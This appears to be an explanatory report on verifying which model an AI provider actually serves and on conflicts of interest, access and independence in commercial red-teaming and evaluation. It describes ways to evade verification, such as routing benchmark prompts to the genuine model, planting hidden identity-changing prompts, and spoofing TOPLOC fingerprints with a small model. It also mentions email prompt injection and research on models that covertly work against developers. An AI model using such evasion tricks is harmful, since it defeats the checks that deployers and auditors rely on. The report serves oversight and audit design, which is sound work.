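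For now, Song's design is much further from handling large models. Its most complete published test took about seven and a half minutes on one GPU to prove an answer from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

### Testing a service from outside

Most deployers use services that offer neither attestations nor proofs, so they can only compare the answers they get with those they expect from the right model. Cai and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with open models, so they could compare against the genuine version.

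| Check | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Train a classifier to recognise each model's writing | A different model, or a different size of the same model | Quantised versions, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Ask the model what it is | Its family and developer, if it answers truthfully | Its size and whether the provider has quantised it |
| Compare the distribution of answers | Quantisation of large models, if it affects enough of the answers | Quantisation of small models, or of large ones in 20% of answers |
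| Run standard benchmarks | A much weaker model | Quantised versions, which score almost the same |
| Compare the probabilities the model gives to each token | Even quantisation or a minor change of version | Any change, if the provider hides or fakes the probabilities |

The classifiers did much better in earlier work by Sun and colleagues, which compared different models. They were right about 98% of the time for unrelated models and about 80% of the time for models of different sizes in the same family. They failed on quantised versions because these produce output almost exactly like that of the originals.

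To compare distributions, Cai and colleagues used a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. If $x$ and $x'$ are two answers from the genuine model, $y$ and $y'$ are two from the service, and $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same token, then

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The value is zero if the two sources are identical, and it grows as answers from one source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other. To judge whether chance could explain an observed value, the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the value each time. Cai and colleagues set the test to give a false alarm 5% of the time. When a quantised model supplied a fifth of the answers, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, no more often than expected from false alarms alone.

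An honest provider can also fail such tests. Cai and colleagues compared services with a local copy of the same model on 100 prompts, using settings that should make a model repeat itself exactly. None of the services matched the local copy. Different chips and software round numbers differently, and one changed token can alter the rest of the answer.

A provider that wants to cheat has an easier task than one that only cuts costs. It can recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. It can also add a hidden instruction telling a model that it is a different one. When models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba were told this way that they were Meta's LLaMA, they usually gave the wrong name, though some occasionally contradicted the instruction.

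The deployer of a closed model has no genuine copy to compare it with. V could help by saving the model's answers to some unpublished prompts on the day of its test. A deployer could later send the same prompts and look for signs that the model had changed since the test, but this would not show whether the developer had given V a special model. Prompts that the model sometimes refuses would be the most useful, because a change in safety training may barely affect the ordinary text that most of these checks examine.

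### Activation fingerprints

Activations are the numbers that a model calculates internally while it processes text. They depend on the exact weights and the exact prompt, so they identify a model much more precisely than its words do. Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, developed a way to make a compact fingerprint from them:

1. As the provider generates an answer, it takes the 128 largest activations in the model's last layer after every 32 tokens. Rounding errors affect large values less than small ones.
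2. It encodes those values and their positions in 258 bytes. Storing all the activations would take 262 kilobytes.
3. A checker who has the same weights feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the model. The model can process finished text all at once, up to 100 times faster than writing it.
4. The checker compares its own largest activations with the fingerprint and accepts small differences.

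TOPLOC's fingerprints for a 1,024-token answer take up about 8 kilobytes, compared with almost 19 megabytes for a FlashProve proof. In tests on four models with 2,000 prompts, TOPLOC accepted every answer from the right model and rejected every answer from a wrong one. It also worked across different GPUs and software.

TOPLOC has a loophole, which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. A provider can have a small model write the answer, then run the large model over the finished text to get the correct fingerprint. This still saves money, because processing existing text takes much less compute than generating it. The fingerprint therefore proves that the named model processed the text, but not that it generated it. This matters for safety because a poorly guarded small model could have written a harmful answer that the large model would have refused.

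Token-DiFR, a method from Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, compares each token in an answer with the token that a trusted copy of the model would have chosen, allowing for harmless numerical differences. A small model's choices should stand out in this comparison.

With both methods, the checker needs the model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can check an open model, but the developer of a closed model would have to give an outside evaluator secure access. Song points out that ordinary customers lack the hidden prompts and random seeds as well. TOPLOC also has difficulty detecting when a provider runs a model at lower precision, a common way to cut costs. In early experiments, 8-bit and 16-bit versions of a model produced such similar fingerprints that a checker might need the same hardware and software as the provider to tell them apart reliably.

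### Same weights, different behaviour

Proof that the weights match doesn't show that the tested system is the same as the one in use, because a system prompt can change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Ong and colleagues tried three altered system prompts, which told a model to advertise a vitamin supplement, to avoid talking about homelessness and poverty, or to praise tacos. TOPLOC rejected all the answers generated with these prompts, because a changed prompt also changes the activations, but a check of the weights' hash alone would have passed them.

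A filter can make a product safer than the model V tested, and tools can make it less safe. Suppose V tested a model as a plain chatbot, and the deployer connects it to a company's inbox. The product is exposed to prompt injection through emails, which V's 2% doesn't cover. The amount of reasoning the provider allows can matter too. Reasoning and screening together made a large difference to Claude Opus 4.8's results in the coding test described earlier.

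Song's design addresses part of this problem by having the provider commit to the hidden prompts, the rules for choosing words and the reasoning settings as well as the weights. The provider then can't quietly change the system prompt or reduce the model's reasoning. A filter that uses a separate model would need its own commitment. The proof can't establish that a tool's output was true, for example that a web page contained the text the model received.

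An enclave could cover more of the product if the developer included the system prompt, the filters and the tool software in the measured image. Any edit to them would then change the measurement, so it would no longer match the audited one. The mismatch would be correct, since nobody has tested the edited version. But many companies revise their prompts often, and they would need either frequent audits or a rule about which changes are too small to matter.

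Deployers add their own prompts and tools, which no proof from the provider can cover. If those additions could affect safety, the deployer needs a test of the finished product.

### What each method leaves to trust

| Method | What a deployer can confirm | What the deployer still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | The audited weights were loaded on genuine hardware | The chip's maker, and anyone with physical access to the machine |
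| Full zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced this answer, at least in whole-number form | The mathematics behind the proof, and the program that checks it |
| Sampled proof | Most of the computation was right, or the model was broadly the right one | The provider not to make small changes |
| TOPLOC | The named model processed this text | The checker who has the weights, and the provider not to have used another model to write the answer |
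| Outside tests | The answers resemble those of a reference model | The source of the reference answers, and the provider not to have recognised the test |

With the first three methods, the deployer also needs V's own record of the hash or commitment for the model V tested. Without that record, a provider could give a valid proof that it is running a model V never tested.

Only outside tests can be run without the provider's help, and Cai and colleagues concluded in 2025 that none of them could reliably catch a provider determined to hide a substitution. A deployer that needs stronger evidence about a hosted model therefore has to ask for it before signing the contract, while the provider still has a reason to agree.

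## Conflicts of interest in commercial red-teaming

Even if a deployer has proof that vendor V ran the stated test on the model now in use, the 2% could still be too favorable because of who hired V. A company that sells a model with a commercial test result attached has usually chosen and paid the tester. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, Garcia and Siegel Singh go further, writing that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, since FAR.AI and some government institutes choose for themselves what to test.

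### How payment can lower a score without a lie

Suppose four vendors would honestly measure attack success rates of 2%, 5%, 8% and 12% on the same model because some have better attacks. A client who wants to fix the model should hire the vendor who measures 12%, but one who wants a good figure for a catalogue would prefer the vendor who measures 2%, and could find that vendor by asking all four for a trial run.

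The client also decides what gets tested. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but not when it operated a computer. A client with a model like this could order only the coding test.

A client that gets a bad result may be able to keep it private, fix the worst failures and order another test. It makes sense to improve a product this way, but it is a poor way to produce a public score unless readers learn how many tests came before the published one and what changed between them.

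The prospect of repeat business can bias a red-teaming result without anyone making anything up. Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 attempts, of which 20 clearly succeed and 40 produce borderline answers. It can defend reporting a success rate of either 2% or 6%. It can also stop when the agreed week is over or spend another week looking for a better attack. If the vendor needs next year's contract, its staff have a reason to settle both questions in the client's favour.

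*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes some less obvious conflicts of interest. Testers who used to work for a developer may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope for a job at the company they are testing, or receive bonuses that depend on its financial performance.

### Vendors that sell both the test and the remedy

Some testing vendors gain from a *high* failure rate. Lakera, for instance, sells a red-teaming service, Lakera Red, and a filter for a model's inputs and outputs, Lakera Guard. A company that learns from Lakera Red that its chatbot is easy to attack has a reason to buy Lakera Guard.

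Cisco, which sells networking and security products, published a test of this kind in January 2025. Its researchers, including staff from Robust Intelligence, a testing company Cisco had bought, attacked the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with 50 prompts from HarmBench, and all 50 attacks succeeded. Cisco concluded that businesses should use third-party guardrails. It had announced a product with such guardrails two weeks earlier.

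Cisco's commercial interest is plain, but it doesn't make the result wrong. By the rule of three, 50 successes in 50 independent trials imply a true success rate of at least about 94%, at 95% confidence. Cisco named its source of prompts and reported a 96% rate for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so readers could see that DeepSeek's model was not unusual among open models. Cisco's interest is more likely to have affected its recommendation than its count. Businesses could also respond by choosing another model or keeping this one away from sensitive data, and neither would earn Cisco anything.

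The vendor's incentive reverses once the customer has bought the filter. If the vendor tests the system again, it is grading its own product, and a low rate helps justify the renewal. A deployer who receives a "before and after" comparison from one vendor therefore has reason to suspect that the first rate is too high and the second too low.

Vendors have a good argument for selling both red-teaming and defences. People who attack models every day know which defences fail, and a filter built without that knowledge would probably be worse.

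### Vendors that belong to someone else

Larger companies have bought several well-known testing vendors, and announced each purchase publicly:

| Testing vendor | Buyer | Announced | What else the buyer sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | Network and security products, including protection for AI systems |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | Security products, including protection for AI systems |
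| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | Security products, including protection for AI systems |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | AI models, and a platform for running agents |

The three security companies presented their purchases as a way to offer testing and protection together, so they have the conflict just described on a larger scale. Promptfoo's position is different because its buyer, OpenAI, develops models. Promptfoo makes a widely used open-source red-teaming tool, and before the purchase it had published security reports on models from OpenAI and its competitors. OpenAI said it would build Promptfoo's technology into its agent platform and expected to continue the open-source project.

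OpenAI gains if its own models look safe and its rivals' models don't. It would struggle to bias Promptfoo's open-source code unnoticed, because anyone can read the code and compare versions. However, Promptfoo generates some attacks on its own servers, where outsiders can't inspect the process. A buyer comparing an OpenAI model with a rival's could check whether the ranking holds under a second tool from an unrelated company.

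A developer can also fund a tester without owning it. The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with money from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch later said that its contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

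Yet in April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and published a score of about 10%. This score isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's, since OpenAI had used more computing power and a different set of problems. Still, Epoch published an unflattering result about its own funder, which the funding alone would not have led readers to expect. The harm came from keeping the funding secret, because readers couldn't take it into account for about six weeks after Epoch published the benchmark.

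### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture is a consulting company that helps other businesses adopt AI. In September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that Accenture would work inside Anthropic to evaluate its models, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes red-teaming, tests of safeguards and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

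The two companies already did a good deal of business together:

- In March 2024, they announced a joint arrangement with Amazon's cloud division, under which Accenture (2024) would train more than 1,400 engineers to specialise in Anthropic's models.
- In December 2025, they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. Anthropic called Accenture's use of its coding product, Claude Code, its "largest ever deployment".
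- Under the same agreement, they would develop products together for banks, hospitals and governments, and both would invest in a Claude centre inside Accenture. Accenture described its own spending as a way "to drive Claude adoption at scale".
- Accenture also sells Cyber.AI, a security product that it launched with Anthropic.

A serious finding against Claude could therefore make some of Accenture's own products harder to sell. But Accenture isn't tied to a single developer. BNN Bloomberg's *Accenture, Anthropic strike multi-year partnership to boost AI adoption* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar deal with OpenAI a week earlier. Anthropic also became a competitor in May 2026, when it launched a services company with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and another investment firm. According to Fortune (2026), the new company competes directly with the largest consulting firms. Someone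 looking for bias could use these facts to predict either that Accenture would be too kind to Anthropic or that it would be too harsh.

The companies disclosed all of these ties, although the disclosures are spread across several announcements. Anthropic announced that it will fund the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government money would be better but that neither source exists yet. Investors apparently liked the arrangement, since Accenture's shares rose 7% after the news, according to Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026).

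Whether Accenture counts as independent depends on which rule is used. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the developer or depend on it financially or operationally. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published on the day of the Accenture announcement, goes further and rules out evaluators with "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture seems unlikely to meet that condition unless "significant" is measured relative to its total revenue.

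Accenture's revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. If Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, an invented figure in line with the planned investment, that would be about 0.3% of the total. The history of auditing suggests that even a share this small could affect a firm's judgement. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. This was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was very important to the partners and Houston office that handled the account. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the people at Accenture who evaluate Claude answer to, or share bonuses with, the people who sell it than to ask how much of Accenture's revenue comes from Anthropic.

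None of this shows that Accenture has softened a finding. Evaluators can depend on a developer in some way and still criticise it. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, received non-public material from Anthropic for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, and found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR doesn't sell Claude to businesses, so its example doesn't prove that Accenture would do the same.

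### Ranking one's own customers

A company that runs a ranking has a conflict of interest if it makes money from some of the companies it ranks. Microsoft ranks models by safety in its Foundry catalogue and earns revenue when customers use them. It also owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, one of the ranked developers, after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft names the public benchmark it uses, so an outsider with access to the models can repeat the measurement, which limits how far Microsoft could favour any developer.

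LMArena ranks chatbots by asking the public to vote between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on the site before releasing Llama 4. Publishing only the best of many results lets luck inflate a model's rank. The same happens when a developer repeats a safety test and reports only the best score. LMArena answered that any developer could test unreleased models and that doing so helped developers find what people prefer. The ranking measures popularity rather than safety, and LMArena did not yet sell evaluations to developers when the paper appeared. It began selling them later in 2025, so rules that benefit the companies it ranks now also benefit its customers.

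### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

These examples show a motive, but they don't show that payment changes what auditors report. The best evidence that it does comes from a randomised trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

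Gujarat required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measured their emissions into air and water. Each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. The researchers took 473 factories and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 kept the old arrangement. The new rules made these changes:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory could no longer choose.
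2. **Pay.** The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
3. **Back-checks.** Independent engineers returned to a random sample of factories soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
4. **Reward for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

The engineers also measured emissions at factories under the old rules. Ordinary auditors had reported that 7% of these factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) in chimney gas, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which suggests they did not come from instruments.

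Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Some auditors worked for both groups of factories at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Emissions from factories under the new rules also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations relative to the other group, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

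The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or back-checks would have achieved without the other. This matters for AI because reformers might be tempted to adopt only the cheapest part.

AI testing most resembles chimney emissions testing in its structure, since the company under test picks the tester, pays it and can replace it. But chimney gas has a physical concentration, which two competent engineers should measure at roughly the same value, while honest red teams can get widely different results. This also makes assigning testers at random riskier, because a weak team will, in good faith, report a reassuringly low rate of successful attacks.

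The stakes were also higher in Gujarat, where the regulator could fine or close a factory over a bad reading, so factories had a strong reason to want false readings. A bad AI safety score may lose a developer a sale or have no consequences. The trial is strong evidence that the way an auditor is chosen and paid can corrupt its reports, and that new rules can largely fix this. It doesn't provide an estimate of how large the distortion is in commercial red-teaming, where nobody seems to have run a comparable trial.

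### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Like a safety score, it involves more judgement than a pollution reading. Rating agencies once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974.

*Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P's ratings were lower. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. The rise was limited to bonds where the conflict of interest was strongest, namely those that would bring in higher fees or had weaker credit.

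This wasn't a randomised trial, so something else that changed at S&P in 1974 could have raised the ratings. The higher ratings may also have been more accurate. But a general change of method would probably have raised all ratings, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for them to rise more where fees were higher.

The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. Issuers paid for the ratings and could take their business to another agency if they disliked one. But the fees can't explain the whole failure, because the agencies also relied on models that badly underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices.

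In one way, AI testing may be more exposed to conflicts of interest than bond rating, because a company that wants a safety score can choose among many vendors with little public record, whereas a bond issuer usually had to deal with two or three agencies whose ratings investors knew well. But a bad safety score can come to light sooner, since people often publish ways around a model's safeguards within days of its release, while it can take years for defaults to reveal a bad bond rating.

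### The case for letting the client pay

A developer can give a tester things outsiders cannot get, such as an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or training records. Anthropic argues that evaluators inside a company can also talk to employees, follow decisions as managers make them, and check whether the company keeps its safety promises. An unpaid outsider with a public account can do none of this. Developers could give the same access to a tester appointed by someone else, but they would have to trust a stranger with their most valuable secrets.

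A company about to release a model can hire a commercial red-teaming firm within a week, and the firm's findings are most useful while there is still time to fix the faults. Clients who test for this purpose want the firm to find faults, so they have little reason to hire a weak attacker. A conflict of interest arises when the same client takes a report it ordered for its engineers and publishes the favourable parts for its customers.

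Expertise is another reason to use commercial firms. Anthropic expects Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI to help it judge the models. People with such knowledge often have it because they sell AI services, so banning testers from all other business would exclude some of the better-informed ones. Such a ban seems reasonable for the tests that the public relies on most, but harder to justify for routine checks.

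A vendor also has a reputation to protect, because it should lose customers if its scores prove worthless. Research on credit ratings has tested this argument, with mixed results. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that when Fitch began to compete seriously with Moody's and S&P for the same paying issuers, the older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting default. By contrast, Xia found in 2014 that S&P's ratings became more informative about companies that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, had started to cover.

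If AI testing works similarly, adding more client-paid vendors won't help much, but a few testers independent of the developers could make the paid ones more careful. Concern for reputation also works only if readers can connect a failure to a tester. That is hard when someone breaks a model that V scored at 2%, because V can truthfully reply that its score allowed for some successful attacks.

### Pooled funds, assigned auditors and random re-tests

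Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would select and pay the assessors, so that no developer pays its own. Developers might contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. When the proposal was made in 2025, this was $10 million to $50 million for each leading company, similar to what a large US company pays its auditors. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set the entry requirements for assessors and rotate them after a fixed period. Assessors would also get a protected channel for reporting interference.

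Those sums are small compared with the Accenture partnership, in which Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year. The two aren't equivalent, because part of that money is for building capacity that other developers could use. Still, a fund on the scale proposed in 2025 probably couldn't pay for a team inside every developer.

Under the clearinghouse proposal that Garcia and Siegel Singh published in September 2026, a US federal body would accredit auditors against minimum standards and oversee them. Developers who opt in would finance the system through fees. The clearinghouse would match auditors to audits, so developers could no longer shop for a lenient auditor. This arrangement is close to the Gujarat trial's rules for assigning and paying auditors.

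The weak point is that developers opt in, so one that expects a bad result can stay out unless large buyers or a law require a clearinghouse audit. The clearinghouse would also need protection from political pressure. Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors to do the testing because, they argue, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But an agency that decides who audits whom could still help a company it favours.

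The United States considered neutral assignment in 2010, when the Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities. The final law only required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea, and the commission never put it into practice. Rating agencies already had an established business to defend, so a similar scheme may be easier to introduce in AI testing while the market is young.

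Fixed fees remove the temptation to win work by offering a cheap, shallow test, but they don't reward effort, so a tester may stop early. Back-checks addressed this problem in Gujarat, though they would need adapting for AI testing. A second team could regrade the first tester's saved answers and re-run the same attacks, and large differences would count against the first tester. If the second team instead breaks the model with better attacks, the first tester may have been honest but less skilled. Buyers should hear about that too, but treating it as misconduct would make it risky for any tester to take on a hard job.

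Paying evaluators for accuracy may also conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's view that they should refuse any reward that depends on their findings. Read literally, this would forbid bonuses for discovering flaws, which encourage testers to exaggerate. It might also forbid the bonus used in Gujarat, which gave auditors no reason to favour either side because it rewarded agreement with an independent check, whatever the result.

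In each of these schemes, someone must choose the standards and the people who apply them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. A pooled fund could produce such a system if developers nominated most of its board, even though no developer would pay its own tester directly.

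## Independence, access and publication rights of outside evaluators

A pooled fund or an assigned auditor would change who pays for a test, but the developer would still hold the models, the logs and the confidential information. Even an evaluator with no financial tie to the developer can miss a fault because it saw only the finished model, or find one but have to leave the evidence out of its report. Before trusting an outside evaluation, a reader needs to know what the evaluator could see, who could edit its report, and what ties it had to the developer and the developer's rivals.

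### What the evaluator could see

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can send prompts to a released model and read the answers. An evaluator with more access might also test checkpoints (versions saved during training), read the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while reasoning), search the developer's monitoring records, or interview the people who trained the model.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, thinks outside evaluators have mostly seen too little. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for some time. Many risks also depend on how well the company monitors its models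 and responds to warnings. The paper cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face that arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

Apollo Research would gain work from wider access, but the argument for it is still sound. A deployer who wants to know whether a chatbot resists jailbreaks can learn a lot from a good test run through an ordinary account. Privileged access is more important when a developer makes claims about its training, its internal use of models or its monitoring.

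In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how far an auditor has to take the developer's word:

- **Level 1** is a time-limited audit of particular systems. The auditor has limited access and trusts that the information the company supplies is accurate and complete. Existing outside evaluations mostly resemble this level.
- **Level 2** adds deeper access and covers the company as well as its models, including its internal use of AI and its safety decisions. The auditor can compare the company's statements with records and staff accounts, but still trusts it not to have hidden or altered them.
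- **Level 3** replaces much of that trust with continuing checks that the auditor makes directly.
- **Level 4** is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Rival governments could rely on it in a treaty.

Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a baseline for all developers of frontier AI (the most capable models) and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, because auditors lacked the technical tools and organisations to check a company continuously without depending on its cooperation. FlashProve has since supplied one such tool, a practical way to prove that particular model weights produced an answer. But auditors also need to confirm that the company has handed over every relevant log and disclosed every training run, which a proof about one answer can't show.

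### Ties to the developer: the AEF-1 standard

AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations") is the most developed attempt to standardise what evaluators disclose. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published it on 4 December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, the nonprofit research lab Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. The standard includes a checklist for evaluators to complete.

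It sets these conditions on an evaluator's ties:

- **Control.** The developer did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- **Conflicts of interest.** The evaluator clearly disclosed any potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation.
- **Ownership.** As part of that disclosure, the evaluator reports shares in it held by the developer's competitors.
- **Employment.** The evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

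Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that these conditions have many loopholes. He compares them with the rules of medical and scientific journals, which have dealt with industry influence for much longer.

| Gap in AEF-1, according to Bak-Coleman | Example |
|---|---|
| The employment question covers only current jobs, not recent ones | A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on a report that covered OpenAI |
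| It doesn't cover past consulting | A former OpenAI consultant, listed as a contributor to GPT-4o's system card, later co-wrote Transluce's evaluation of that model |
| It doesn't cover job offers or talks | A member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic while assessing the company |
| A competitor may control the evaluator, provided the evaluator discloses the competitor's shares | Anthropic invested in the company Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI |
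| No question covers a sibling's shares or a donor's investments | An invented evaluator gives his shares to his sister and takes funding from a charity whose founder invested in the developer |

The failure to disclose past employment is the hardest gap to defend, because it would be easy to fix. The journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Evaluators have good reason to hire people who recently worked at a developer, because those people know where to look for problems. This is a reason not to ban such hires, but evaluators could still tell readers where these people used to work.

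The job talks are a less clear-cut failure. METR correctly answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, but it included the talks in its own list of disclosures, which is Bak-Coleman's source for them. The question didn't require this, though the general condition on conflicts arguably did. A less careful evaluator could have answered the question and left the talks out.

Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire or still holds its shares in the company. He prefers the rule that two American heart associations use when writing treatment guidelines, which treats ties to competing manufacturers as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

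In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) looks at where the Forum's members get their money and staff. Wealthy donors invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and people move between all three. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would trust the assessment materially less. He thinks readers would be suspicious if oil companies had the same connections to the groups that assessed them.

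These ties show that donors could influence evaluators, but not that they have changed a finding. Bak-Coleman says his point is about structure and public trust rather than anyone's intentions, and he exempts a few organisations, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, from his general description. Donors may have more effect on which risks evaluators study than on what they report, and a checklist about a single evaluation would miss that influence.

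People involved in the Forum responded to the earlier post by pointing him to AEF-1, which led him to write a second post. He published it on 3 December 2026, so they have had little time to answer its specific criticisms.

His remaining objection is that an evaluator may hold back because it wants the developer to invite it again. Disclosure can't remove that incentive. Transluce, for example, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it intends to follow a six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but that the details are not final. Transluce will therefore write its first report while OpenAI can still decide how much access to give it for the second. This doesn't mean that Transluce will soften the report, and readers can take the plan into account because Transluce has published it.

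### The September letter on embedded evaluators

In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems and staff. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, which more than 200 people have signed. Its authors want developers to meet five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers don't own or govern them, and the letter's limits on other business and on payment, described earlier, apply.
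2. **Several points of view.** Each developer embeds more than one organisation and lets them explain where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can publish their methods, findings, evidence and terms of access, and can speak to the company's board without anyone filtering what they say. Developers may redact only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and must do so within a time limit.
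4. **Protection from retaliation.** Developers don't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions. The letter mentions protection from lawsuits and funding that continues after a bad result.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems, data and offices as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one.

Many of the signatories, including leaders of Transluce and FAR.AI, would benefit from these terms. That is a reason to examine the conditions on their merits, and most of them would also help a reader. The third permits redactions for "intellectual property", a term broad enough to cover most of what goes on inside an AI company. The fourth covers lawsuits and loss of funding but omits the withdrawal of access, which a developer could carry out quietly by not renewing an agreement.

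The signatories themselves regard embedding as an addition to public transparency and wider access for researchers, not a substitute for them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed example so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. Although this estimate is not a safety score, the assessment shows how access and publication rights affect what a reader can verify.

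According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

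Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR got more access than it had expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself and relied on records and interviews. One useful record showed when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. Outsiders see only release dates, so they can't tell how long a model has been helping to build its successor. On the assurance scale, this work seems closest to level 2, since METR could compare statements with internal data but depended on Anthropic to supply it.

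On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited publication rights, so a reader can't assume that Accenture, for example, works on the same terms as METR.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. A composite of many benchmarks gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the recent acceleration.

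Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. At the top of the report, METR states that it could share its main conclusions freely but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other AI developers move faster.

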